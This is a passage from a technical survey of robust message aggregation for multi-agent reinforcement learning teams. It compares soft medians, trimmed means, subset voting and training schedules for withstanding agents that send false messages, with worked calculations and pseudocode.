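$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}F\left(\frac{m-x_i}{T}\right)=\frac n2$$

A lie can change its own term by at most 1, however far away it is, so the output stays bounded while the liars are a minority. A distant lie still affects the output, as it does with a hard median but not with the Soft Medoid. If $n-m$ honest senders agree and $m$ liars report huge values, the output moves by $T\ln\frac{n-m}{n-2m}$, which is $0.29T$ for one liar among five senders and $1.1T$ for two.

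LapSum has an advantage for training encoders. Differentiating the equation gives each sender's share of the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}=\frac{e^{-|m-x_i|/T}}{\sum_j e^{-|m-x_j|/T}}$$

These shares are always positive, unlike those of the Soft Medoid (see the section on temperature). At $T=0.2$ the running example gives an output of 1.18 and shares of 0.15, 0.24, 0.40, 0.19 and 0.01. With the last message at 100, the output still rounds to 1.18, and any single liar can shift it by at most 0.27.

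The same soft counting gives a soft top-$k$ mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$ and are close to 1 for the $k$ largest values. A mask at each end makes a trimmed mean. Let $h_i$ be the mask for the $b$ largest values and $l_i$ the mask for the $b$ smallest:

$$h_i=F\left(\frac{x_i-H}{T}\right),\quad l_i=F\left(\frac{L-x_i}{T}\right),\qquad\sum_ih_i=\sum_il_i=b$$

The two sums fix the thresholds $H$ and $L$. The share of each message that survives is $1-h_i-l_i$, which is never negative because $L$ is below $H$, and the soft trimmed mean is

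$$\mathrm{tm}_b(x)\approx\frac1{n-2b}\sum_{i=1}^n(1-h_i-l_i)\,x_i$$

With $b=1$ and $T=0.1$, the surviving shares in the running example are 0.36, 0.74, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.03. The output is 1.16, against 1.17 for the hard trimmed mean. The sender at 0.9 keeps more than a third of its weight because its neighbour at 1.0 is close, while the sender at 2.0 is isolated and keeps almost none. If the sender at 2.0 reports 100 instead, the output is 1.15. As its report grows, the upper threshold rises only about half as fast, so the sender's surviving share still decays exponentially.

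*Fast LapSum* (Antczak, Książek and colleagues, 2026) made the mask fast enough for a billion values. At that size, it runs 457 times faster than the original. A team of five doesn't need the speed, but the paper's formulas for the mask and its gradient are easier to implement. *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a rival, DFTopK, designed for choosing items to show users. It places the threshold halfway between the $k$-th and the next value, so the mask's weights add up only roughly to $k$. A trimmed mean made from it should divide by the actual sum of the surviving shares, or the output will be off even when every message is the same. DFTopK's threshold also passes gradient only to the two values beside it, while LapSum's passes gradient to every value, as Antczak and colleagues point out.

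### Designs that fail or need care

The soft sort of Blondel and colleagues looks attractive because it is fast and often agrees exactly with hard sorting. It uses the permutahedron, the set of all weighted averages of reorderings of the input. Hard sorting finds the point of this set farthest in the direction $(1,2,\dots,n)$. Soft sorting adds a quadratic penalty of strength $T$, and so finds the point nearest to $(1,2,\dots,n)/T$ instead. The middle entry of that point is the soft median.

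At $T=1$, the middle entry for the five honest messages is exactly 1.1. If the last sender reports 100 instead, the middle entry becomes 20.88, the plain mean. This happens because the method averages neighbouring positions together when the gap between their values exceeds $1/T$, and one huge gap causes all the positions to be averaged together. In this example, the last sender starts to move the middle entry when it reports more than 3.8, and above 10.1 the middle entry is exactly the mean. Tests on honest messages would never reveal this. The paper's other version, which uses an entropy penalty, does worse, giving about 97.5 when the last sender reports 100.

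At a lower temperature, only larger gaps cause averaging, but they can still cause it unless the messages have a fixed range and $T$ is below one divided by that range. In that case, the layer is a hard median, with the hard median's sparse gradient.

Relaxed sorting networks hold up better. A sorting network sorts by comparing pairs of values in a fixed pattern and swapping those in the wrong order. The relaxed version, as Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, implement it, replaces each swap with a blend:

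$$\text{softmin}(a,b)=\sigma b+(1-\sigma)a,\qquad\text{softmax pair}(a,b)=\sigma a+(1-\sigma)b,\qquad \sigma=\frac1{1+e^{-(a-b)/T}}$$

Each blend differs from the true minimum or maximum by at most $0.28T$, because the wrongly assigned weight falls exponentially as the two values move apart. Later comparisons can't amplify earlier errors. A common type of network for eight values has six rounds of comparisons, so its median is always within $1.7T$ of the hard median, and it passes the test against any minority.

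Optimal transport can also provide a soft sort. It distributes the messages' weight over evenly spaced anchor points, moving it as little as possible, with a penalty that spreads the weight out. With the entropy penalty and fixed anchors, a far message contributes exponentially little to the middle anchor, so the method passes. But Paulus and colleagues first standardise the inputs, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and then squash them to between 0 and 1. This makes the temperature independent of the inputs' scale, which helps optimisation but leaves the method highly vulnerable to an agent that sends false messages.

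Standardising five messages always puts a single huge lie two standard deviations above the mean and the honest messages half a standard deviation below it. Making the lie ten times larger does not change these values, so the liar's weight stays fixed while its message grows. At a temperature of 0.1, a full soft sort gives the liar about 2% of the weight in the middle position, enough for a report of 1,000 to move the median by about 21. The same problem affects any layer that scales its temperature by the spread of the incoming messages, since the liar can increase the spread.

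The last design weights each input by its closeness to the mean $\bar x$, using the weights $\mathrm{softmax}(-|x_i-\bar x|/T)$. Zhang and Wu (2025) call it generalized median pooling in *Anisotropic Pooling for LUT-realizable CNN Image Restoration*, and use it to combine four estimates of a small piece of an image, one for each rotation. At low temperature $T$, it selects the input nearest to the mean, which in the running example is 1.4 rather than the median.

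It passes the test with one liar. At $T=1$ the output is 1.23 for the honest messages and 1.14 when the last sender reports 100, because the mean stays much closer to the four honest messages than to the lie. Two liars can defeat it by coordinating their messages. Suppose the first three senders are honest, one liar reports 100 and the other reports 25.75. The mean of all five is then 25.75, so the second liar's message equals the mean and gets practically all the weight. If the first liar reports a larger value, the second can raise its own to match the new mean, so the output has no upper limit. Two liars are enough in a team of any size. This is harmless in image restoration, where the estimates don't collude, but it rules the design out for a team with several possible liars.

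### What the temperature does to the gradient

A message's weight in a soft median isn't the same as its share of the gradient. Moving a message changes the output directly, in proportion to its weight, but also changes all the weights. For the Soft Medoid in one dimension, the share of sender $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_k}=s_k-\frac1T\sum_i s_i\,(x_i-a)\,\frac{\partial D_i}{\partial x_k}$$

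The second term can be larger than the first. The table shows the results for the running example, with the hard median and the mean for comparison.

| Temperature | Output | Share at 0.9 | at 1.0 | at 1.1 | at 1.4 | at 2.0 | Largest shift by one liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard median | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 1.04 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.34 |
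| 10 | 1.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Mean | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | unlimited |

At $T=1$ the sender at 2.0 has a negative share. If it raises its value, its weight falls faster than its message grows, so the output falls. When the receiver would do better with a higher value, training therefore pushes this sender down, towards its teammates, and pushes the others up. This is the correct gradient for the layer, but it applies even when the unusual report is honest. LapSum avoids this sign reversal, which is a reason to prefer it where rare observations matter.

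The table also shows that a low temperature makes the gradient noisier. By the variance formula for hard medians, the noise grows with the sum of the squared shares. That sum is 0.37 at $T=1$, close to the trimmed mean's 0.33, but 1.10 at $T=0.1$, slightly worse than the hard median's 1. Grover and colleagues warn that lower temperatures make the approximation closer but increase the variance. In a collision detection example, Paulus and colleagues found that low temperatures also made individual gradients larger, and they recommend clipping them.

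High temperatures restore gradient to most senders but weaken the protection against moderate lies. At $T=10$, the sender at 2.0 can do the most damage by reporting about −2.5. A high temperature can help against far lies. In a simulation with 50 points, *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* found less error at high temperatures than with the hard medoid when the false points were very far away, because the layer then averaged the honest points. The error could be higher when there were many false points and they were closer. In the paper's graph networks, temperatures between 0.2 and 1 balanced accuracy and robustness best, and robustness peaked at about 0.2.

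Those numbers won't transfer to an agent team, because the right temperature depends on the scale of the messages. Multiplying every message by ten has the same effect on a softmax's weights as dividing the temperature by ten. Blondel and colleagues note that in their own method, too, a model that can rescale its outputs can absorb the temperature. The layer's softness can therefore change even when the temperature is fixed. As encoders train, they may enlarge their messages until the layer is practically hard, or shrink them until it is nearly a mean. Keeping messages in a fixed range limits the enlargement, and logging the ratio of the honest spread to $T$ reveals changes in either direction. If the designer normalises messages, the constants should come from training and stay fixed afterwards, so that a liar can't alter them.

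A soft layer may still not give a useful gradient to a sender whose message is far from the rest. Suppose four teammates send 1 and the fifth, because of a constant offset, sends 6. In a Soft Medoid at $T=1$, the fifth teammate's weight is less than one in a million. At $T=5$, its share of the gradient is about −0.02. LapSum at $T=5$ raises that share to 0.11, but the layer then outputs 1.77, while the hard median is 1. Sharing one encoder among the teammates is still the better remedy.

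### Annealing and the gap at deployment

Annealing means starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training. At the start, when the encoders' outputs are arbitrary and senders are most likely to be stuck at the extremes, nearly all senders receive gradient. By the end, the receiver uses something close to a hard median. Lowering the temperature before the senders have found a common scale would cut off gradient to the same senders that a hard median would have.

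There seems to be no published comparison of annealed and fixed temperatures for a median in an agent team. The graph-network papers use a fixed temperature, selected by searching over a range. A sensible schedule would start with $T$ near the honest spread, lower it gradually and hold the final value long enough for the receiver to adapt. Comparing this team with one trained at the final temperature throughout would show whether annealing helped.

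A receiver trained with a soft median and deployed with a hard one can get different values from those it learned to interpret. In the running example, a receiver trained with a Soft Medoid at $T=1$ would have learned to interpret 1.13, or 1.25 at $T=10$, but would get 1.10 once deployed. The gap is zero when the honest messages are symmetric around the median and small when they lie close together. It is largest when the messages are lopsided, such as when one agent reports something the others can't see. Nobody appears to have measured this gap on an agent team.

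The simplest solution is to keep the soft median instead of switching to a hard one. A soft median that passes the boundedness test is a robust aggregator, and at $T=1$ the hard median would reduce the largest shift in the example only from 0.34 to 0.30. If a hard median is necessary, for instance because a safety argument relies on its exact properties, the receiver can train a while longer on hard medians with the encoders fixed.

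### Hard forward pass, soft backward pass

The straight-through method removes the mismatch by using two functions at once. The receiver gets the hard median, but backpropagation uses the gradient of a soft one. With $f$ for the hard function and $f_T$ for the soft one, a program computes

$$f(x)+f_T(x)-\mathrm{sg}\big(f_T(x)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, short for stop-gradient, makes the software treat its argument as a constant, and the program treats $f(x)$ as a constant too. The two soft terms cancel in the output, leaving the hard median, while the gradient comes only from the soft term in the middle. Antczak and colleagues train this way to find images that fool a classifier by changing a limited number of pixels. The forward pass changes no more pixels than the limit allows, and LapSum supplies the gradient.

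If a team is honest during training, a substitute that fails the boundedness test can still supply the gradient, because the backward pass is no longer used by the time anyone lies. Even the mean could supply it, giving every sender an equal share. But this would bias training. A lone sender whose report never changes the hard median would be trained as though it did, and its encoder could learn to send information that never reaches the receiver. A soft gradient at a moderate temperature reduces this bias because it gives a smaller share to senders far from the middle.

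Paulus and colleagues point out that if a program applies the straight-through method separately to two functions and then multiplies their outputs, the hard value of each scales the gradient of the other, and a hard zero blocks it. This mistake is easy to make with a soft median, which is a product of weights and messages. In the running example, with a Soft Medoid at $T=1$, making only the weights straight-through and then multiplying them by the messages changes the five shares to −0.14, 0.06, 1.17, 0.00 and −0.09. Applying the method to the whole median gives the intended shares of 0.06, 0.32, 0.46, 0.22 and −0.06. The same mistake is possible with a trimmed mean made from masks.

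### Cost and software

Speed should hardly affect the choice for a small team. NeuralSort and the Soft Medoid compare every pair of messages, so the computation they need grows with the square of the team's size. For five messages of 64 numbers, NeuralSort needs 1,600 differences per receiver, fewer than the 4,096 multiplications in a 64 × 64 network layer. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* rejected a soft-sorted median as too slow, but that version used optimal transport in graph networks that aggregate over many nodes in every layer.

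Paulus and colleagues timed a forward and backward pass on 4,096 values. A relaxed sorting network took 1.0 milliseconds, about 3.8 times as long as hard sorting, while SoftSort took 16 milliseconds and NeuralSort took 37. The permutahedron method used the least memory, and optimal transport was among the slowest.

The libraries SoftJAX (for JAX) and SoftTorch (for PyTorch) offer soft versions of ordinary functions, including the median. Users can choose between NeuralSort, SoftSort, sorting networks, optimal transport and the permutahedron method. LapSum needs separate code, as do the Soft Medoid and Soft Median, which work on whole vectors. NeuralSort is the default for the median, and the libraries smooth its absolute values, which removes the gradient jumps that the original has when two messages tie. SoftSort keeps such jumps because it relies on a hard sort. A wrapper applies the straight-through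 method to a whole function.

The "smooth" mode gives every message some weight, whereas the other modes can give distant messages exactly zero weight and so bring back some of the sparsity that the soft layer was meant to remove. Before deploying a library's median as the team's defence, it is worth running the boundedness test on the function exactly as the program calls it, because standardisation inside the function can undo the protection expected from the formula.

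For a team with separate numbers in each coordinate, LapSum is the strongest candidate on these calculations, but NeuralSort is easier to install. The table shows how many of five agents must lie to move each output without limit.

| Substitute | Liars needed | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| LapSum median | 3 | Unusual honest reports matter, and every sender should get a gradient of the same sign |
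| NeuralSort or SoftSort median | 3 | A library function for separate coordinates is enough |
| Soft Medoid or Soft Median | 3 | Each message should stand or fall as a whole |
| Soft trimmed mean, $b=1$ | 2 | At most one liar is likely, and less noisy gradients are worth the risk |
| Relaxed sorting network | 3 | There are thousands of messages |
| Hard median with straight-through gradient | 3 | The deployed layer must be an exact median |
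| Generalized median pooling | 2 | Liars can't collude |
| Permutahedron, or optimal transport on standardised inputs | 1 | Only as the backward pass behind a hard median |

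## Choosing how to train the team

After choosing an aggregator, a designer must decide how to train the team with it. The options below range from leaving an already trained team unchanged to having the receiver learn how to combine messages. Researchers have tested adversarial training and random subsets of messages on communicating agents. Nobody appears to have tested training the agents' encoders through a median, so the case for it rests on the gradients derived above and on evidence from related networks.

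### Swapping in the median after training

The easiest option is to train with the mean as usual and replace it with a median at deployment, but then neither the senders nor the receiver have trained for the change. Suppose each of five teammates sends 1 when it sees a hazard and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.2 when one teammate sees the hazard and 0.6 when three do, so the receiver can tell how many saw it. After the swap, one report gives a median of 0, and three give a median of 1, which the receiver has learned to interpret as a warning from all five.

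Like the switch from a soft median to a hard one, the swap reduces return only slightly when honest messages lie close together or are symmetric around their median. Running the finished team with a median and no liars is enough to check this. If clean return falls, training only the receiver further could teach it what 0 and 1 now mean, but it couldn't recover the count, because the median doesn't contain it.

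Hu and colleagues argue for defending a trained team without retraining it, because multi-agent training is sensitive to reward assignment and other settings, and existing defences work only for the threat assumed in training, so each new threat means retraining. Their module, Herald, checks each incoming message against a learned prediction of how the team's state evolves, and on a clean channel it forwards every message unchanged. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) identifies faulty agents from their behaviour and can then cut their links, also without retraining. On a simulated grid of 100 traffic lights, with 10% of them stuck on one phase, the detector ranked a faulty light as more suspect than an honest one 98% of the time. With 25 lights, 10% of which received inverted queue readings, the figure was 84%. Such a detector needs a record of behaviour before it can flag anyone, whereas a median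 limits the effect of a false message from the first one sent, so a team could use both.

### Training through the median with honest teammates

Training with the median in place gives the receiver the same kind of input it will get in deployment, and it rewards the encoders only for information that changes the median. In the hazard example, the encoders gain only if several senders respond to the same hazard. The protection comes from the aggregator's formula, so it doesn't depend on which attacks the designer thought of.

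The main drawbacks are the sparse gradients and permanently trimmed senders described earlier. Honest training also doesn't penalize disagreement. A team whose messages are 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may earn the same clean return as one whose messages are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. One liar can move the first team's median by 0.01 and the second team's by 0.4, but no liars are present during training, so the loss doesn't push the honest messages closer together.

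### Adding simulated liars

Replacing some messages with false ones during training makes the loss include the harm they cause. This trains the encoders to close the gaps around the median, and the receiver to act cautiously where gaps remain.

Training with liars also spreads the gradient across more senders. Without liars, the median passes the gradient only to the sender whose value ranks third of five. If one sender, chosen at random, instead sends an extremely high or extremely low value with equal probability, I calculate by hand that the sender originally ranked third receives the gradient 40% of the time, and those originally ranked second and fourth receive it 30% of the time each. If two liars both send very high values, the median is the largest honest value, so the gradient goes to the highest honest sender.

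Tests of adversarial training on agents have been less encouraging. Sun and colleagues alternated between training an agent and training the attackers that sent it false messages. The agent was no more robust than one trained normally. They suspect this was because there were too many agents, the agent couldn't tell which channels were false, and the false messages differed too much from honest ones. However, their agents had no robust aggregator. A median would reduce the shifts that the policy had to handle, so adversarial training might work better with one.

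*CP-uniGuard* (2025), on robots that share what they perceive, objects more generally that adversarial training needs much more computation, may not generalise to new attacks and often lowers accuracy. Researchers are still developing it for learned communication. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, train against generated adversaries, and *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) applies a version of adversarial training to two existing communication methods. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) trains a filter that detects a false message and reconstructs the original, and tests it on CommNet and other systems. Sun and colleagues point out that training this filter requires labels showing which messages are false.

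With a median, the simulated liars can be simple, because any extreme number pushes a coordinate as far as one liar can in that direction. A reasonable start is therefore the random attack that Sun and colleagues used in one of their environments, which sets each coordinate to 1 or −1. But it will rarely find the most harmful combination of pushes across 64 coordinates, so a final evaluation still needs an attacker that learns.

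### Training on random subsets of messages

Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), the method of Sun and colleagues, is the main alternative to training through a median. At every training step, each agent picks $k$ of its $n$ incoming messages at random and acts on those alone. Training can use any reinforcement learning algorithm and includes no lying agents. In deployment, each agent runs the same policy on every subset of $k$ messages, then takes the action that most subsets lead to if actions are discrete, or the median of the actions in each coordinate if they are continuous. The vote and the median are used only in deployment, so no gradient passes through them.

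For continuous actions, the guarantee requires that more than half of the subsets contain no false message. With $m$ liars, the condition is

$$\binom{n-m}{k}>\frac12\binom{n}{k}$$

A $k$ of 1 always satisfies it if the liars are a minority. The largest $k$ allowed falls quickly as liars are added:

| Messages received | 1 liar | 2 liars | 3 liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | not possible |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
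| 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 29 | 14 | 8 | 5 |

To be protected against two liars among its five teammates, an agent must therefore choose each candidate action from a single teammate's message. It cannot combine what two teammates have seen, whatever the encoders send.

For discrete actions, the winning action must have more votes than there are subsets containing a liar:

$$u_{\max}>\binom{n}{k}-\binom{n-m}{k}$$

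With eight messages, two liars and $k=2$, 13 of the 28 subsets include a liar, so if the winning action gets at least 14 votes, at least one of those votes comes from a fully honest subset. An agent can check the vote count at every step. If the winning action gets at least 14 votes at every step, the return is no lower than the worst return the policy could get from random honest subsets, which may be well below the average.

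The guarantee for continuous actions is weaker. Each coordinate of the action lies within the range that honest subsets produce, which is reassuring for speeds of 40 and 50 miles per hour but not if half the subsets steer left around an obstacle and half steer right. The bound on return is

$$V_{\text{attacked}}\ge V_{\text{clean}}-\frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

$V_{\text{clean}}$ is the return of the subset policy without liars, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ measure how much the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state can differ between two actions in the honest range. In a deterministic environment, two slightly different actions that lead to slightly different states give $\epsilon_P$ its maximum value of 2. With $\gamma=0.99$,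 the bound then allows a loss of 198 times $V_{\max}$, which guarantees nothing, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem for continuous control.

Sun and colleagues ran the main experiments in two environments. In FoodCollector, nine agents search for food of their own colour, and an agent that sees another's food sends that agent the location. An agent loses 0.5 points for each step with food still uneaten, so one that never finishes loses 100 points over the 200 steps. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers and tell each other what customers requested. Both experiments used $k=2$, the largest value allowed for two liars, and measured the reward of one agent under attack.

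The paper shows rewards only in charts, without giving numbers for each condition. With one or two liars, AME's reward was similar to its reward with none. With three liars, more than its guarantee covers, it still did better than undefended and adversarially trained agents. Those agents' rewards dropped sharply, and strong learned attackers sometimes pushed them below the reward of an agent that didn't communicate. Raising $k$ increased the clean reward but made the agent more vulnerable.

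Agents in the two main environments followed fixed communication rules, so neither environment tests learned messages. In a third task, nine agents each saw small patches of a handwritten digit and exchanged learned messages of 32 numbers. AME stayed robust there too, while attacks significantly misled the undefended agents. The two main environments also suit a method that relies on agreement, because all distributors sample the same underlying demand and every message a FoodCollector agent receives is about its own food. Like a median, AME can discard important information that only one teammate has. With eight teammates, just 7 of the 28 pairs include that teammate's message, and the other 21 can outvote them.

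Sun and colleagues didn't explore one advantage of subsets for training encoders. Because the messages are chosen at random, regardless of their values, a sender with an extreme message gets a gradient as often as any other. If the receiver averages the $k$ chosen messages, each sender's expected share is $1/n$. Under the same assumptions as before, the noise is $n/k$ times that of a full average, or 2.5 times for five messages and $k=2$, compared with 5 times for a median. Training would also favor encoders that repeat important information across senders, since any one sender is often missing.

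AME adds no computation during training, but in deployment it runs the policy once per subset, which is 36 times for nine messages and $k=2$. A large team can run only a sample of the subsets, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. With eight messages and two liars, both messages in a random pair are honest 54% of the time. *Among Us* (2023) samples subsets only in deployment, for robots that share learned features. A robot compares its result with and without a sampled group of teammates, and tries other groups until it finds one that agrees with it.

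### Letting the receiver learn its own aggregator

A designer could also give the receiver a general network and train it to combine messages robustly. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* sets a strict goal for such a network, which counts as robust to an agent only if that agent's messages don't make the cooperative agents perform worse at all.

Dutta, Safran and Valiant (2026), in *The Median is Easier than it Looks*, prove that an ordinary ReLU network of depth 46, with width proportional to the number of inputs, can approximate the median with very small error. The network repeatedly estimates a window around the median and sets everything outside it to zero, until few enough values remain to sort. They also give a simpler network of depth 3 whose width grows with the square of the number of inputs. Its first layer compares every pair of inputs,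 and its second selects the input that won the right number of comparisons. For a team of five, a small ReLU network can compute the median exactly by sorting, so representing the median is not the obstacle.

These proofs don't show that training would find such a network. Dutta and colleagues set the weights by hand, and for five inputs and an average squared error of 0.0001, their bound for the depth-3 network allows weights of up to 75 million. Training with honest teammates also doesn't favor a median, and if the mean carries more information, the receiver will learn something closer to the mean.

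Even a network that had learned a good approximation might not be safe. Dutta and colleagues average the error over inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. An average squared error of 0.0001 could mean an error of 1, the whole range, on one input in 10,000, and an attacker can search for that input. The risk is greater outside the range, because the output of a ReLU network eventually becomes linear in any one message as that message grows. Unless the slope is exactly zero, a lying agent has unlimited influence, so a learned aggregator needs a fixed message range that the receiver enforces.

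In *Beyond Weighted Summation*, Bozyigit (2026) trained networks to choose how they aggregate. Each modified neuron blends its usual weighted sum with one or two nonlinear alternatives and learns the proportions. One alternative, F-Mean, weights each input by a learned power of its size, and the other, Gaussian Support, by how close it is to the other inputs. The networks classified small images with and without random noise added at test time. In a simple fully connected network, the blend of all three raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.2% on clean images and from 51.5% to 54.7% on noisy ones. In a convolutional network, it was slightly less accurate than the standard version on both. Its "robustness score", which is noisy accuracy divided by clean accuracy, was still higher because the blend lowered clean accuracy more than noisy accuracy.

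Robustness to random noise doesn't imply robustness to liars. By hand calculation, both alternatives fail the boundedness test on the running example when the last sender reports 100:

- F-Mean gives about 64 with an exponent of 0.45, which is typical of what the networks learned. The plain mean gives 20.88. Any positive exponent gives larger inputs more weight, so a high lie does more damage than it would to an average.
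- Gaussian Support gives about 6.9 with a width of 5. The formula counts each input's similarity to itself, so the lie keeps about 6% of the weight however far away it is, and a report of 1,000 raises the output to about 60. Removing self-similarity would stop one liar, but two who sent the same value would support each other.

The networks also left roughly 20% to 30% of the weight on the ordinary sum. If a receiver's output were 75% hard median and 25% mean, the false report of 100 would still move it by 4.9. A safer design would let the receiver learn a blend of bounded aggregators, such as a median and a trimmed mean, because any weighted average of the two is also bounded.

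### One training run through the layer

AME is the better starting point if the team can run the extra passes, a $k$ of at least 2 is enough, and the actions are discrete or can safely be averaged. Training through the layer is more attractive when AME would need $k=1$, since a median or trimmed mean still uses all the messages in every pass.

The pseudocode below is for that second case. In the comments, "tested" means researchers have used the step in communicating teams without a median, and "related" means they have used it in another kind of system. Steps marked "suggested" follow from the arguments above, and their percentages are starting points for tuning.

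```
n = messages per receiver
m = liars to withstand, with 2m < n
b = m                                         # related
E, P = one encoder and one policy,
       shared by all agents                   # tested

for each update:
    stage = "mean" for the first 10%,         # suggested
            "soft" for the next 60%, lowering T,
            "final" for the last 30%, T fixed

    for each episode in the batch:
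        liars = none                          # tested
        if stage is "final", in 1 episode of 4:
            liars = 1 to m random senders     # suggested

        for each time step:
            for each agent i:
                z[i] = squash(E(obs[i]))      # tested
            for each receiver r:
                M = messages from teammates of r
                replace liars' entries in M with constants
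                if stage is "mean":
                    c = mean(M)               # tested
                else:
                    c = soft_trimmed_mean(M, b, T)   # suggested
                action[r] = P(obs[r], c)      # tested

    recompute z, M and c from the stored observations
    update P and E on the reinforcement learning loss
    write the log
```

**The receiver's own observation bypasses the aggregator.** It is the only input that teammates cannot falsify, and a median could discard it in favor of the other messages. CommNet has a similar bypass.

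**The trimming number $m$ equals the number of liars the team must withstand.** *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) describes the same rule for agents that exchange what they learn during training. If messages can go missing, the receiver should count those that arrive and ignore them all when there are fewer than $2m+1$. Training should include some of these cases so that the policy learns to act without the messages. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) criticises defences that, like this one, assume a limited number of corrupted channels.

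**Training starts with the mean and then anneals toward the median or trimmed mean.** The mean stage serves the same purpose as a high starting temperature. It should be short, because encoders trained on averages for too long may settle on a code that a median destroys.

**The update recomputes the messages.** Many reinforcement learning programs store what an agent received and treat it as fixed data. If the program did this with messages, the policy would still learn, but the encoders would get no gradient. The false messages must stay constant, however, or the encoders would train on them.

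**Liars appear late and in a minority of episodes.** Before the final stage, the soft layer may be close to a mean, so one extreme lie would swamp the honest messages. Some lies should be extreme, and others should copy the highest or lowest honest value. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when agents exchange parameters, false values within the accepted range can still introduce a systematic bias.

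**The log covers each sender as well as the team.** It should record selection frequency, gradient norm at the message, the ratio of honest spread to $T$, and the distance from the median to the nearest honest value on each side, which is how far one liar can move a hard median. It should also record clean return and return with liars separately, because an average of the two can hide a fall in either. A team trained without communication is a useful baseline. If the clean return is no higher than that team's, the messages aren't helping, and robustness to false ones has little value.

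## Which messages survive a median

None of these training methods can help a team if its encoders learn a code whose information the median discards. Three simple codes for five senders show what information a median can and cannot preserve. Numbers without a citation are hand calculations.

### One coordinate per sender

Suppose five senders each know one private bit, such as whether their own camera sees a pedestrian, and each sends a message of five numbers. Sender $i$ puts its bit in coordinate $i$ and zeros everywhere else, so at least four of the five values in each coordinate are zero. The mean outputs one fifth of each bit, and a receiver can multiply by five to recover them all. The median outputs zero in every coordinate. So does the trimmed mean with $b=1$, because it drops the largest value in each coordinate, the only one that could differ from zero.

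Training can't fix this. The sender of a 1 gets no gradient, and any gradient in that coordinate goes to senders that haven't seen the pedestrian. The receiver's input in that coordinate never changes, so the receiver gains nothing by using it.

A soft median preserves part of a lone sender's signal. When one sender reports 1 and four report 0, LapSum outputs 0.15 at $T=1$ and 0.03 at $T=0.1$. Encoders could therefore settle on a code that relies on one sender early in annealing, then lose it as the temperature falls.

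Noise has a similar effect. *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves that when servers combine gradients with a median, adding symmetric, single-peaked noise to the gradients moves the expected median toward the mean, while the median's variance grows with the variance of the noise. If the five senders here add normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average output rises by 0.18 when the bit is 1, but individual outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.54. The receiver would need to average about nine repeats to bring that standard deviation down to 0.18.

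Medians have also discarded rare information in real training, though from gradients rather than messages. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter another, and so on. With median-type aggregators, the classifier learned only the two most common of the ten digits, even though no worker sent false gradients.

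### A shared estimate

Now suppose all five senders report the same quantity in the same coordinate, such as the distance to an obstacle that they all see. Their values are 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 metres. The mean is 4.04, the trimmed mean 4.03 and the median 4.0. One lying sender can move the median by at most 0.1 metres.

This code is also easy to train. Whichever sender provides the median message has seen the obstacle, so the gradient always reaches an encoder whose input is relevant to the answer.

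### A private value between brackets

A median can pass on one sender's private value if the other senders' messages are split evenly above and below it. For example, if four senders always send −1, −1, +1 and +1, and the fifth sends a private value $v$ between −1 and +1, the median is exactly $v$ and the fifth sender gets the whole gradient. The trimmed mean with $b=1$ gives $v/3$, and the mean gives $v/5$.

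If one of the +1 senders switches to −1, the values are −1, −1, −1, $v$ and +1, and the median becomes −1 instead of $v$. The sender can also lie less obviously by sending a value $u$ between −1 and $v$. The median is then $u$, which looks like an ordinary report from the fifth sender.

Five coordinates can carry all five private values this way. With the senders arranged in a ring, the two senders after sender $i$ send +1 in coordinate $i$ and the other two send −1. If every sender is honest, the team loses nothing compared with averaging, but one dishonest sender can forge any of the five values.

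Separate encoders with large constant offsets could start close to this code, with one sender's value always in the middle for a given coordinate and the others' values on either side. A shared encoder can produce this fixed arrangement only if it receives the agent's identity or something that reveals it.

Broadcasting makes bracketing less efficient. In a team of six where no agent hears its own message, five agents must receive $v$, but the brackets balance for at most three of them. A second coordinate with different brackets can deliver $v$ to the other two.

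| Code | Mean | Trimmed mean, $b=1$ | Median | Medians one liar can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate per sender, bit = 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared estimate $x$, all agree | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| Private $v$ between brackets | $v/5$ | $v/3$ | $v$ | −1 to +1 |

Training through a median with only honest teammates therefore doesn't force redundancy. Bracketing and shared estimates can both achieve a high clean return, and the loss is lower when messages carry whichever facts help the receiver more.

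### How the honest spread limits a liar

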